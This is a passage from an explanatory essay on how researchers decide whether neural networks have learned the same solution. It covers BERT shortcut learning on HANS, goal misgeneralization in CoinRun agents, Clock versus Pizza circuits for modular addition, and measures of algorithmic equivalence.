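The convexity gap can detect rises in loss that the ordinary barrier does not. If the loss at five evenly spaced points on the line is 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the barrier between the two ends is zero, because the loss never exceeds 0.5. But the loss rises from 0.4 to 0.5 between the second and fourth points, so the convexity gap is 0.1. Groups based on the convexity gap predicted HANS scores better than groups based on the ordinary barrier.

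The procedure split the networks into groups of 88 and 12. On the HANS pairs where the shared-words shortcut fails, the larger group averaged 30.1% accuracy and the smaller 9.6%. So the loss measured between the networks on ordinary data was related to how they behaved on unusual sentences.

The larger group had not learned the intended rule either. Juneja and colleagues describe it as sensitive to grammatical structure but prone to the shortcut about complete phrases and clauses. A network using this shortcut would infer "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". The smaller group behaved more as if sentences were unordered collections of words. The groups therefore differ mostly in which unintended rule they learned, one of which is closer to the intended rule.

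The groups also differ slightly in ordinary accuracy, at 84.4% and 83.9%. This half-point gap is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger group, compared with 1.86 times for the gap on HANS. The barriers might therefore only separate better networks from worse ones. The best evidence against this is that networks that avoided the shortcut tested by HANS's phrase-and-clause pairs tended to have lower MNLI accuracy. A difference in rules could produce this pattern, but a general difference in quality would not.

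Straight lines are only one way to connect two networks. A curved path can be found by keeping the two ends fixed and training the points between them to have a low loss. Juneja and colleagues easily found such paths between a network from each group, with almost constant MNLI loss along the way. This fits earlier work in which other researchers connected separately trained networks by curved paths. The count of solutions thus depends on the kind of connection:

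| Criterion | Groups among the 100 networks |
|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy within 1.2 percentage points | 1 |
| Connection by a straight line | 2 |
| Connection by any low-loss path | 1, if such paths exist for every pair |

For anyone who cares about word order, the single group in the last row is a merging error. HANS performance was worse along the curved path than at its ends, even though MNLI loss barely changed. Chaining from network A to network C caused the same kind of error.

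### How far the grouping can be trusted

Reordered units probably don't explain the barriers here. All 100 runs began from the same pretrained weights, so corresponding units should still be in the same positions. To check, Juneja and colleagues applied the alignment method of Ainsworth and colleagues within each attention head, and it left the order unchanged. They acknowledge that a better reordering might exist.

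The shared start also makes parameter distance useful, though it was nearly useless for networks trained from different random weights. Plain distance between the fine-tuned weights grouped the networks very clearly and predicted their HANS behaviour well. Someone comparing copies fine-tuned from one model could reasonably try this measure first, because it takes much less computation than comparing all pairs by straight lines, which took 114 GPU hours.

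The evidence that the groups differ is stronger than the evidence that there are exactly two. Networks near the boundary behaved more like members of the other group, and the usual clustering methods return however many groups the user requests. Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. The barriers were about as high as BERT's but showed no clear clusters, yet the clustering method still divided the networks into two groups. RoBERTa also did much better than BERT on the shared-words pairs.

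Results on other tasks were mixed. For networks trained to recognise whether two questions mean the same thing, the barriers again separated the networks into two groups, but the groups had similar average F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) on a test with rearranged words, at 43.6% and 42.4%. For networks trained to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, all the substantial barriers involved one network out of 48. That network did better than the other 47 on sentences from unfamiliar sources, so an isolated solution can be the best one, and discarding outliers would have removed it.

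Juneja and colleagues also tried training only the small classifier first and then the whole network. This shrank the convexity gaps and removed the strong clustering. During ordinary fine-tuning on the question task, some networks near the boundary between the groups moved to the larger group late in training, but those near the centre of either group became more firmly part of it, so longer training would probably not have brought all of them to the same rule.

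Brown, Godfrey and colleagues looked for the difference inside the networks in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). From the same 100 networks, they took the ten with the highest shared-words accuracy on HANS and the ten with the lowest, and compared all 190 pairs using CKA and model stitching. Stitching joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and tests the combination. The two parts needed no adapter between them because the networks shared a starting point.

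Both measures used only MNLI data. Joining networks in their early layers barely reduced accuracy, whichever groups they came from. Joining a good network to a bad one after about three quarters of the layers reduced accuracy significantly, while joining two from the same group there still barely reduced it. CKA separated the groups in the same late layers. Brown and colleagues write that CKA was higher between groups than within them. By their definition, this would mean that networks from different groups were more similar, so they may have been describing a dissimilarity score.

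Stitching is the more convincing evidence because it tests whether one network can use the other's activations. But Brown and colleagues grouped the networks by HANS score and left out the 80 in the middle. They did not try to find the groups automatically, so their result shows that the measures can confirm a known difference, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

These dated experiments used small models, and Brown and colleagues caution that larger ones have qualitatively different features. The experiments show that models with equal test scores can follow different rules, but the HANS percentages and the division into two groups are poor guides to current language models. RoBERTa's results suggest that more pretraining can change both.

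### An agent that runs past the coin

The same ambiguity can affect what an agent pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives the only reward, and touching it ends the level. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was against the wall at the right end, so an agent that heads for the coin and one that just heads right would earn the same reward.

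The team then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal.

Heading for the end wall and heading right are also different rules. To separate them, the team made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going. Changing the levels therefore changes how many of three possible rules a test can distinguish:

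| Levels used for comparison | Groups of rules | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end, solid wall | go to coin, go to wall, go right | 1 |
| Coin moved, solid wall | go to coin / go to wall, go right | 2 |
| Coin moved, permeable wall | go to coin / go to wall / go right | 3 |

The agent's network included an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow, and the two followed different rules. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible, while the actor carried on past the wall. Anyone using the critic's estimates to predict the agent's actions would therefore have been wrong.

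An agent that ignores the coin can still get it in many levels where it has been moved, because the coin is often on the way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. With this many levels, the difference of 3.63 points is too large to be due to chance. Armstrong and colleagues attribute it to the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles, and they show a case where the agent jumps against the end wall with the coin behind it. Testing on levels with the coin well off the direct route would better distinguish seeking the coin from moving right than averaging over random coin positions.

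Varying the coin's position during training largely solves the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly, and that more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also reports that more varied training data prevented the failure in CoinRun.

A little variation in training isn't always enough to change the rule an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they instead placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agent still tended to go to the corner unless the region was quite large. In CoinRun, the coin could be anywhere in two per cent of levels. This may explain why the two games differed, since a coin near the start is strong evidence against running to the end.

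Both remedies require the designer to know what to vary. *Goal Misgeneralization* notes that training always holds some features of the world fixed, such as the absence of a pandemic, and that nobody can list them all. It suggests keeping every function that fits the training data and asking a person when the functions disagree. But an agent that needs unanimous agreement among them may ask too often.

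Armstrong and colleagues tried a similar approach with ACE, their company's proprietary algorithm. Using unlabelled images from 50 levels where the coin had been moved, ACE produced two guesses about what earned the reward: reaching the coin or reaching the right-hand end. A person then picked the coin. After more training on that guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of new levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued the average of both guesses. The result is encouraging, but the developers ran the test themselves, and the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. ACE also needed images from levels where the two guesses differed, and the original training set had none.

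### Underspecification

The general name for this ambiguity is underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified in the same sense, because many pairs of numbers satisfy it equally well. Which predictor the procedure returns may then depend on the random seed.

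D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the designer's aim. As an example of such a conflict, they cite an image classifier for skin cancer that relied on ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, so using it improved accuracy on the collected images, and the most accurate predictor would have to use it. In an underspecified problem, the intended predictor can score as well as any other, but the score provides no basis for selecting it.

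To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues retrain a model with different random seeds and give the copies a stress test, an evaluation designed to check a specific behaviour. If the copies perform alike on ordinary data but differ on the stress test, the ordinary data did not determine that behaviour. The researchers found such variation in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. The HANS results on swapped subjects and objects show the same pattern.

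This method can miss an unintended solution that every run reaches. On the passive sentences in HANS, none of the 100 BERT networks scored above 4%, so nearly all the copies agreed on the wrong answers. Langosco and colleagues likewise found that their agents misgeneralised consistently across seeds. The CoinRun training levels fit more than one goal, but the learning algorithm seems to favour running right. Someone who retrained the agent ten times and compared the copies on levels with moved coins could see ten similar runs and count one solution. To recognise it as unintended, they would also need to know that the agent was supposed to stop at the coin.

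## Neural networks that learn modular addition

Differences among the BERT classifiers, and among the CoinRun agents, appeared only on unusual inputs. Addition modulo 59 has no unusual inputs, because there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions and researchers can test a small network on all of them. Any two networks that answer them all correctly therefore count as one solution under the functional criterion.

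The networks could still reach those answers by different procedures. Neel Nanda and colleagues described the procedure inside one such network, later known as the Clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) then reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks often use a different procedure, the Pizza. In 2025, two papers from an overlapping group of researchers argued that all these networks use essentially the same procedure.

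The task is to find the remainder after dividing a + b by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Zhong and colleagues trained small transformers on 80% of the pairs (a, b) and kept those that got all of the other 20% right. Such a network first looks up each input's embedding, a list of numbers (usually 128) that training adjusts. It ends by computing 59 logits, which are scores for the possible answers, and its answer is the one with the highest score.

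Principal components are the directions in which the embeddings vary most. In many trained networks they come in pairs that form a circle, with the number a at the point

(cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/59.

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. With k = 1, the numbers run round the circle in order, like the hours on a clock face. With k = 17, each number is 17 places after the previous one. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

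### Two ways to add on a circle

Take 27 + 24 = 51 on the circle with k = 1, where neighbouring numbers are 6.1° apart. The Clock adds the two angles:

1. Place 27 at 164.7°, which is the point (−0.96, 0.26), and 24 at 146.4°, which is (−0.83, 0.55).
2. Find the point at the sum of the angles by multiplying coordinates, using cos(x + y) = cos x·cos y − sin x·sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x·cos y + cos x·sin y. The result is (0.66, −0.75), at 311.2°.
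3. For each candidate answer c, multiply the coordinates of this point by those of c and add the products. This gives the logit cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest for 51, the number at 311.2°.

The Pizza never multiplies one input by the other:

1. Place 27 and 24 on the circle as before.
2. Average the two points. The midpoint is (−0.90, 0.41), which lies at 155.6°, half of 311.2°.
3. Double the angle. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. The simplest version turns the midpoint into (0.49, −0.58), at 310.4°.
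4. Compare the result with each candidate answer, as in the Clock. The logit is approximately |cos(w(a−b)/2)|·cos(w(a+b−c)), and it is again highest for 51, because the next numbers are about 6° away.

All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The lines for the 59 answers divide the disc into 118 thin slices, two opposite ones for each answer, which explains the name. Opposite points give the same absolute values, which a ReLU layer can easily compute, since |z| = relu(z) + relu(−z). In one network that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 44 hidden units were used for a single circle, and together they doubled the angle more accurately than this simple version does.

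The extra factor in the Pizza's logit, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It would be zero for two numbers exactly opposite each other. Since 59 is odd, no pair is exactly opposite, but 40 and 11, which also add up to 51, come close:

| | 27 and 24 | 40 and 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Places apart on the circle | 3 | 29 |
| Clock: logit of 51 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock: lead over 50 and 52 | 0.0057 | 0.0057 |
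| Pizza: logit of 51 | 0.987 | 0.027 |
| Pizza: lead over 50 and 52 | 0.0056 | 0.00015 |

The midpoint of 40 and 11 is in the right slice, but an error of 0.001 could push it into the next one. The midpoint of 27 and 24 can be off by up to 0.026 and still be in the right slice.

Using several circles reduces this weakness, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle needn't be on another. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks has main circles with k = 17, 3 and 44, where the factor for 40 and 11 is 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39 respectively. The network added 32.8% of the pairs correctly when they kept only one circle of its embedding, and 91.4% when they kept the first six principal components, which form three circles.

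The same network had three fainter circles, on which points nearly opposite each other on a main circle were close together. Removing them lowered accuracy only to 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that such circles help early in training and matter much less later, as the penalty on large weights prunes the network.

### Telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues compared two networks in detail. Model B is an ordinary one-layer transformer, whose attention can multiply one input by the other. Model A has a constant in place of the learned attention, so its attention only adds the inputs.

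The first measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. It is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, averaged over 100 random choices of a, b and c. In the Pizza, the logit depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so the gradients are identical and the score is 100%. For the Clock's formula, the similarity is cos(w(a−b)), which averages zero over all pairs. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%, so Model B is not a pure Pizza, but it doesn't look like a pure Clock either.

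The second measure, distance irrelevance, looks at the logit of the right answer:

q = (average spread among pairs the same distance apart) / (spread over all pairs)

Spread here means standard deviation. In an exact Pizza with one circle, distance alone determines this logit, so q is 0. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Zhong and colleagues regard values below 0.4 as typical of the Pizza and values above it as typical of the Clock. In an exact Clock, every right answer has the same logit, so the spread is zero and q is undefined. A high q means only that most of the variation is unrelated to distance, which could also be true of procedures other than the Clock.

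They also tested how well each formula predicts Model A's logits for all combinations of a, b and c, one circle at a time. The Pizza's formula explained about 99% of the variance on each of the three circles, and the Clock's about 75%. The 75% is weak evidence that Model A uses the Clock, because the two formulas differ in only one factor, and the Clock's would explain about 80% even if a network followed the Pizza's exactly.

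This is good evidence that Model A uses the Pizza. The evidence that Model B uses the Clock is weaker, because its logits on a single circle varied with a + b, which the Clock's formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that an imperfect final step causes this variation.

### Networks between and outside the two types

To find out what decides between the procedures, Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention:

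M′ = αM + (1−α)J

M is the learned attention matrix, J is a matrix of ones, and α is the attention rate. Model A has α = 0 and Model B has α = 1. In one-layer networks of fixed width, low rates gave Pizza-like scores and high rates gave Clock-like scores, with a clear transition between them. The transition came at a higher rate in wider networks. At a width of 1,024, several attempts produced a network with full attention that scored as a Pizza, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5%.

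Some networks fell between the two types. Zhong and colleagues suggest that one network can use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. If so, neither algorithm alone describes the whole network. The algorithm a network appears to use can also change during training. In one network with full attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early and gradually faded.

The plots that show this transition leave out most of the networks. They include only networks whose first four principal components matched simple waves almost perfectly, which was 34.31% of those with one layer, 9.95% with two, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the procedures these networks use for later study. The fully accurate networks may therefore include more than the two types they were able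 to describe.

### One procedure at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe all these networks as approximating the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders. Each remainder narrows the number to a group of candidates, and the groups have only one number in common. For example, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

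Since 59 is prime, it has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues replace the exact groups with "approximate cosets", which are runs of neighbouring numbers on a circle. On Model A's three main circles, the neighbours of 51 are 44 and 58 (k = 17), 12 and 31 (k = 3), and 47 and 55 (k = 44). Each circle on its own barely separates 51 from its neighbours there, but the circles disagree about which numbers those are. Adding up the values of cos(w(51−c)) gives:

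| Candidate c | k = 17 | k = 3 | k = 44 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 58 | 0.99 | −0.62 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 1.94 |
| 55 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 1.86 |

No wrong answer scores higher than the answer 12, so the right answer's lead grows from 0.006 on one circle to 1.06 on three. The Pizza uses the same sum but multiplies each column by its distance factor. For 40 and 11, the right answer, 51, then scores 0.91 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.70.

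McCracken and colleagues argue that the number of frequencies a network needs to give the correct answer a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their trained networks fit this well, except for those with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, where the number of frequencies is about half the modulus (29 for a modulus of 59). Adding a learned embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful.

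The description is based on what they call the simple neuron, a hidden unit whose input is the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* with the same frequency. To test this description, they trained networks with many different settings and replaced the hidden units' values with fitted waves. Accuracy stayed at 100% over much of the range of settings. In the later layers of deeper transformers, they also had to include waves in *a* + *b*.

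They accept that the Clock and the Pizza differ in detail, but compare them to implementations of one search algorithm that store their data differently. Grouping them this way is like calling both versions of Euclid's method one algorithm, and it is reasonable for someone who wants to know how many frequencies a larger modulus needs.

The description is also quite permissive. Any wave is positive on a run of neighbours, so every unit that follows a wave fits the description. McCracken and colleagues also count opposite findings as support for it. With a modulus of 66, networks preferred frequencies that give exact groups, which the researchers took as a sign of remainder-like behaviour. Over 100,000 runs with a modulus of 91, networks showed no such preference, which the researchers took as a sign that approximate groups work just as well.

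They also suggest that the looping curves come from plotting two principal components with different frequencies against each other. In a network trained with modulus 91, every such plot produced a looping curve, while components with the same frequency formed a circle. This probably explains many of the odd shapes, but not why so many networks failed Zhong and colleagues' test. That test scores each component separately and accepts a clean wave of any frequency, so a network with clean waves of several frequencies would pass.

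### A disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a stronger claim, that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They look at the inputs to the first hidden layer after attention, where a Clock should already have added the angles. Their theorem starts from simple neurons. For a given frequency, unit i receives

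cos(θa + φi) + cos(θb + ψi),

where θa and θb are the angles of the two inputs, and φi and ψi are the unit's phases, which set where each wave peaks. If the two phases are equal, this can be rewritten as

(cos θa + cos θb)·cos φi − (sin θa + sin θb)·sin φi.

Every unit then mixes the same two numbers, cos θa + cos θb and sin θa + sin θb. Plotted against each other, these numbers fill a flat disc, in which each point is twice the Pizza's midpoint. If the phases are independent, the units mix four numbers, the cosine and sine of each angle. These keep the two angles separate and form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding the two cosines together and the two sines together flattens the torus into the disc.

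The theorem assumes that all the units are simple, that the phases for the two inputs follow the same distribution, and that they vary over a continuous range. It covers only the cases where the two phases are equal or independent. Networks whose phases are nearly equal fall between these cases, and their shape is technically four-dimensional but almost flat.

The theorem also rules out the Clock almost by assumption. A Clock needs cos(θa + θb), which contains products of the two inputs' coordinates, and no sum of a wave in a and a wave in b can produce it. So the theorem doesn't establish whether Clocks occur, which depends on whether trained networks really have simple units.

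The most direct evidence comes from Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who downloaded and analysed the original Models A and B. In the group of units they examined from each model, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance and formed a disc, so even the standard example of a Clock had the Pizza's shape in these units. In a network that receives the two embeddings side by side, without adding them or using attention, four components each explained about 25% of the variance and formed a torus.

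They then trained many more networks, 703 of each architecture according to the paper's appendix. For every hidden unit they found the pair (a, b) that activates it most, which has a = b if the phases are equal. To compare architectures, they used maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions and rises as they move apart:

| Architectures compared | Discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 |
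| Simple addition and constant attention | 0.097 |
| Simple addition and learned attention | 0.124 |
| Learned attention and side-by-side inputs | 0.172 |
| Simple addition and side-by-side inputs | 0.289 |

The two kinds of attention are closest, though the difference between them is statistically significant, as are all the others.

In 100 further runs of each model, the researchers identified the shapes that the networks form by counting their holes. A disc has none, a circle has one, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed space. The first layer usually formed a disc in models with either kind of attention and a torus in models with side-by-side inputs. The method can miss small holes. It classified some output shapes as discs, but all those that the researchers checked by hand were rings.

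### Does the Clock occur?

Part of this dispute is about facts. In the Clock as Zhong and colleagues describe it, the inputs to the hidden layer contain the angle sum, but in Model B these inputs are almost entirely a disc. The fitted-wave tests also support the conclusion that Model B does not use this Clock, because most of the accuracy remains when the first layer contains no angle sum. Model B's gradient symmetricity of 33% also suggests something other than a pure Clock.

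But the appendices to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' paper weaken the claim that the Clock never occurs. In networks with learned attention, some first-layer units combined a simple wave with a wave in the angle sum, as a Clock would. The researchers describe attention in these networks as a weak non-linear layer. When they repeated Zhong and colleagues' measures, gradient symmetricity differed by 0.775 between the two kinds of attention, which they label a very strong difference. They conclude that both attention networks are "far from vector addition", which is hard to reconcile with the paper's main text.

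The training conditions also differed. Most of their networks had more hidden units than the standard ones used by Zhong and colleagues, who had found that wider networks tend towards the Pizza. Most plausibly, learned attention adds a small Clock-like contribution to something close to a Pizza, and the size of that contribution depends on how the network is trained. Pure Clocks seem to be rare, if they occur at all.

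The new results count more heavily against the two original measures. A network with side-by-side inputs has low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, so it scores like a Clock even though it has no attention to multiply with. The measures can therefore rule out a Pizza, but they can't identify which other kind of network it is.

The rest of the dispute is about the level of description, and more experiments won't resolve it. Consider Model A, Model B and a typical network with side-by-side inputs (S), all fully accurate:

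| Compared by | Groups | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to all 3,481 pairs | A, B, S | 1 |
| Distance irrelevance below or above 0.4 | A / B, S | 2 |
| Shape of the first hidden layer | A, B / S | 2 |
| Approximate Chinese Remainder procedure | A, B, S | 1 |

Two of these criteria count two solutions but disagree about where Model B belongs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues would also count the disc and the torus as one solution, because the disc is a flattened torus and every network eventually maps either shape to a ring of answers. But nearly opposite pairs crowd together at the centre of a disc, whereas a torus keeps them apart. This difference matters to someone who plans to store the weights less precisely, because the network is likely to get the crowded pairs wrong first.

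### Several explanations of one network

So far, we have assumed that each network has only one procedure to describe. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. The task was XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation had to specify which logic gates the network computes and which of its units compute them.

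The team looked for explanations in two ways. In the first, they deleted parts of a network and kept every remaining subnetwork, or circuit, that still computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each circuit by finding logic gates that matched the values of its units. One network with two hidden layers of three units contained 85 such circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each.

In the second, they started from a candidate algorithm and looked for units that matched its intermediate steps. A match had to hold under interventions, meaning that when they replaced an internal value with its value from another input, the network and the algorithm responded in the same way. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches in the same network, including some for each algorithm.

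Several circuits can fit because a network has spare capacity, so different parts can each perform the computation alone. Several algorithms can fit because some combinations of internal values never occur. In one of Méloux and colleagues' examples, a unit receives the NAND and the NOR of the same two inputs. NAND is 0 only if both inputs are 1, and NOR is 1 only if both are 0. The unit could be computing the OR of these two signals or just copying NAND. The results would differ only if NAND were 0 and NOR were 1, which is impossible because the inputs would have to be both 1 and both 0.

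Interventions can force such combinations, so they should rule out some of these explanations. But they left more than one in another XOR network, where the team tested 56 formulas for XOR and found that four still fitted perfectly.

For most purposes, some of the larger counts contain splitting errors, because they include the same algorithm in two places, or one gate under two names, as different explanations. Still, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would help, because one extra unit is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

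Méloux and colleagues did not study modular addition, but the same problem could arise there. If several procedures fit each network, then finding that the Pizza fits Model A and the Clock fits Model B doesn't prove that the two models differ. One would also have to show that no single procedure, at the same level of detail, fits both. Méloux and colleagues also discuss the more pragmatic option of accepting any explanation that lets us predict and control the network well enough for a stated purpose. If the purpose is to predict which sums fail first under noise, an explanation of Model A has to include the distance factor, whatever the rest of the procedure is called.

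## Transformers built to run known algorithms

The dispute over modular addition is hard to settle partly because nobody designed those networks, so a measure of sameness can't be checked against known answers. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) created known answers by writing six algorithms for a single task and producing 100 transformers to run each. They then tested whether a measure could be used to identify which transformers shared an algorithm.

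The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers between 1 and 10 is a permutation, meaning that it contains each number exactly once. The table shows the six algorithms on lists of four numbers between 1 and 4:

| Algorithm | Procedure | [3, 1, 4, 2] | [2, 2, 2, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sort, subtract neighbours, check that all differences are equal | 1, 1, 1: accept | 0, 0, 0: accept |
| 2 | Sort in descending order, add each number's position (from 0), check that all results are equal | 4, 4, 4, 4: accept | 2, 3, 4, 5: reject |
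| 3 | Sort, interleave with the reversed list, add up each pair, check that all sums are equal | 5, 5, 5, 5: accept | 4, 4, 4, 4: accept |
| 4 | Sort, check that odd and even numbers alternate | odd, even, odd, even: accept | all even: reject |
| 5 | Look for two equal numbers | none: accept | found: reject |
| 6 | Replace each number with how many others are smaller, look for two equal results | 2, 0, 3, 1: accept | 0, 0, 0, 0: reject |

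Algorithms 1 to 4 sort the list. Algorithms 5 and 6, which Sun and Toneva call counting-based, rely on the fact that ten numbers between 1 and 10 with no repeats must include all ten. Algorithm 5 also adds each number to the next and checks that the sums are equal. These steps would reject every permutation if applied to the list itself, so they presumably work on the results of the search for repeats.

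All 600 transformers are at least 96% accurate. By outcome they are one solution, by broad strategy two, and by algorithm six.

As described, algorithms 1 and 3 wrongly accept any list that repeats one number throughout, so under the functional criterion they are different solutions from algorithms 2, 4 and 6. A test would rarely reveal this, because only ten of the ten billion possible lists have this form. The accuracy figure also depends on how the lists were chosen, which Sun and Toneva do not describe. Only about 0.04% of possible lists are permutations, so a model that rejected everything would be about 99.96% accurate on lists drawn at random.

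### What it takes to run an algorithm

Matching outputs can't show that a transformer sorts. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose a stricter definition. A network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it, which means that changes inside the network have the effects that the algorithm predicts:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

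L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is a change to the network, and ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm. The map τ translates the network's internal values into values of the algorithm's variables. Applying i to the network, running it and translating the result with τ must give the same values as applying ω(i) to the algorithm and running it.

Geiger and colleagues work through an example in which the algorithm takes four bits. It sets B₁ to 1 if the first two bits are equal, sets B₂ to 1 if the last two are equal, and outputs 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. The network has two hidden units that compute relu(x₁ − x₂) and relu(x₂ − x₁). These values are equal exactly when the first two bits are, so together they encode B₁.

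We can test this by running the network on (1, 0, 1, 1), where B₁ is 0, B₂ is 1 and the output is 0, and then replacing the values of the two units with those from a run on (1, 1, 1, 1). In the algorithm, changing B₁ to 1 changes the output to 1, so the network's output must also change to 1. Another network could count the ones and check whether the total is even. It would give the same answers for all 16 inputs, but it might have no units that hold B₁.

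Sun and Toneva used this definition to produce their transformers. They wrote each algorithm in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, and compiled it into weights. They then trained 100 new transformers per algorithm, starting from random weights, to respond to internal changes the way the compiled one does. The new transformers had 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 attention heads and embeddings of 32 to 2,048 numbers, so most pairs can't be compared weight by weight.

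The answer key is approximate, because training only pushes each transformer towards its algorithm. It also has the same weakness as the definition, in that a network that fits one algorithm may fit another too, as Méloux and colleagues found with XOR.

### Why the level has to be fixed

Sun and Toneva prove that the mechanistic criterion becomes equivalent to the functional one if two networks count as using the same algorithm whenever some algorithm is an abstraction of both. Any two networks with the same outputs share the one-step algorithm "take the input and give the answer", so a perfect sorter and a perfect counter would count as the same solution.

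Looking instead for a common implementation fails in a similar way. A larger network could run the sorter and the counter side by side and average their identical outputs, so both algorithms would be abstractions of that network. Sun and Toneva therefore define an interpretation as an algorithm described at a chosen level, with a fixed set of variables.

The translation between network and algorithm also needs limits. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network matches every algorithm if any translation is allowed. They also trained flexible translations for language models with random weights. In tests that replaced internal values, as in the four-bit example, the models matched an algorithm for completing sentences with the right name 100% of the time. These models had learned nothing, so the match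 evidently came from the translation.

Allowing only linear translations avoids this problem but misses any information a network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a translation may be. Anyone who reports that two networks share an algorithm should therefore also report the level of description and the permitted translations, because changing either can change the conclusion.

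Given these choices, Sun and Toneva call two interpretations equivalent if they have exactly the same implementations. Sharing some implementations isn't enough. The side-by-side network implements both sorting and counting, but a network that only sorts doesn't implement counting, so the two interpretations aren't equivalent.

### The Congruity procedure

Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. Their procedure, Congruity, compares two models without anyone having to describe what either computes:

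1. Make a variant of each model by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Run the models and their variants on the same inputs and record the hidden activations.
3. Check whether model 1 is closer to its own variant than to model 2. The distance is the error that remains after the best linear map (of limited size) from one model's activations to the other's, taken in whichever direction is worse.
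4. Do the same for model 2.
5. Repeat with new variants. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of rounds in which models 1 and 2 were closer to their own variants.
6. Calculate 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

If both models come from the same set of implementations, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If each is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0. With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.7, the score is 0.5.

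The variants are meant to keep irrelevant activity from determining the result. The small networks F and G from earlier differ only in a large signal that G never uses. Setting that signal to zero turns G into F, and changing it in other ways produces variants of G that differ from each other as much as they do from F.

The formula can give a perfect score to two sets of variants that are easy to tell apart, because p₁ and p₂ can cancel out. Suppose model 1's variants are nearly identical, while model 2's are scattered in all directions around them. With enough dimensions, two scattered variants are typically about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the centre. Model 1 is then always closer to its own variant and model 2 never is, so p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0 and the score is 1. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would reveal such cases.

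### From a score to a count

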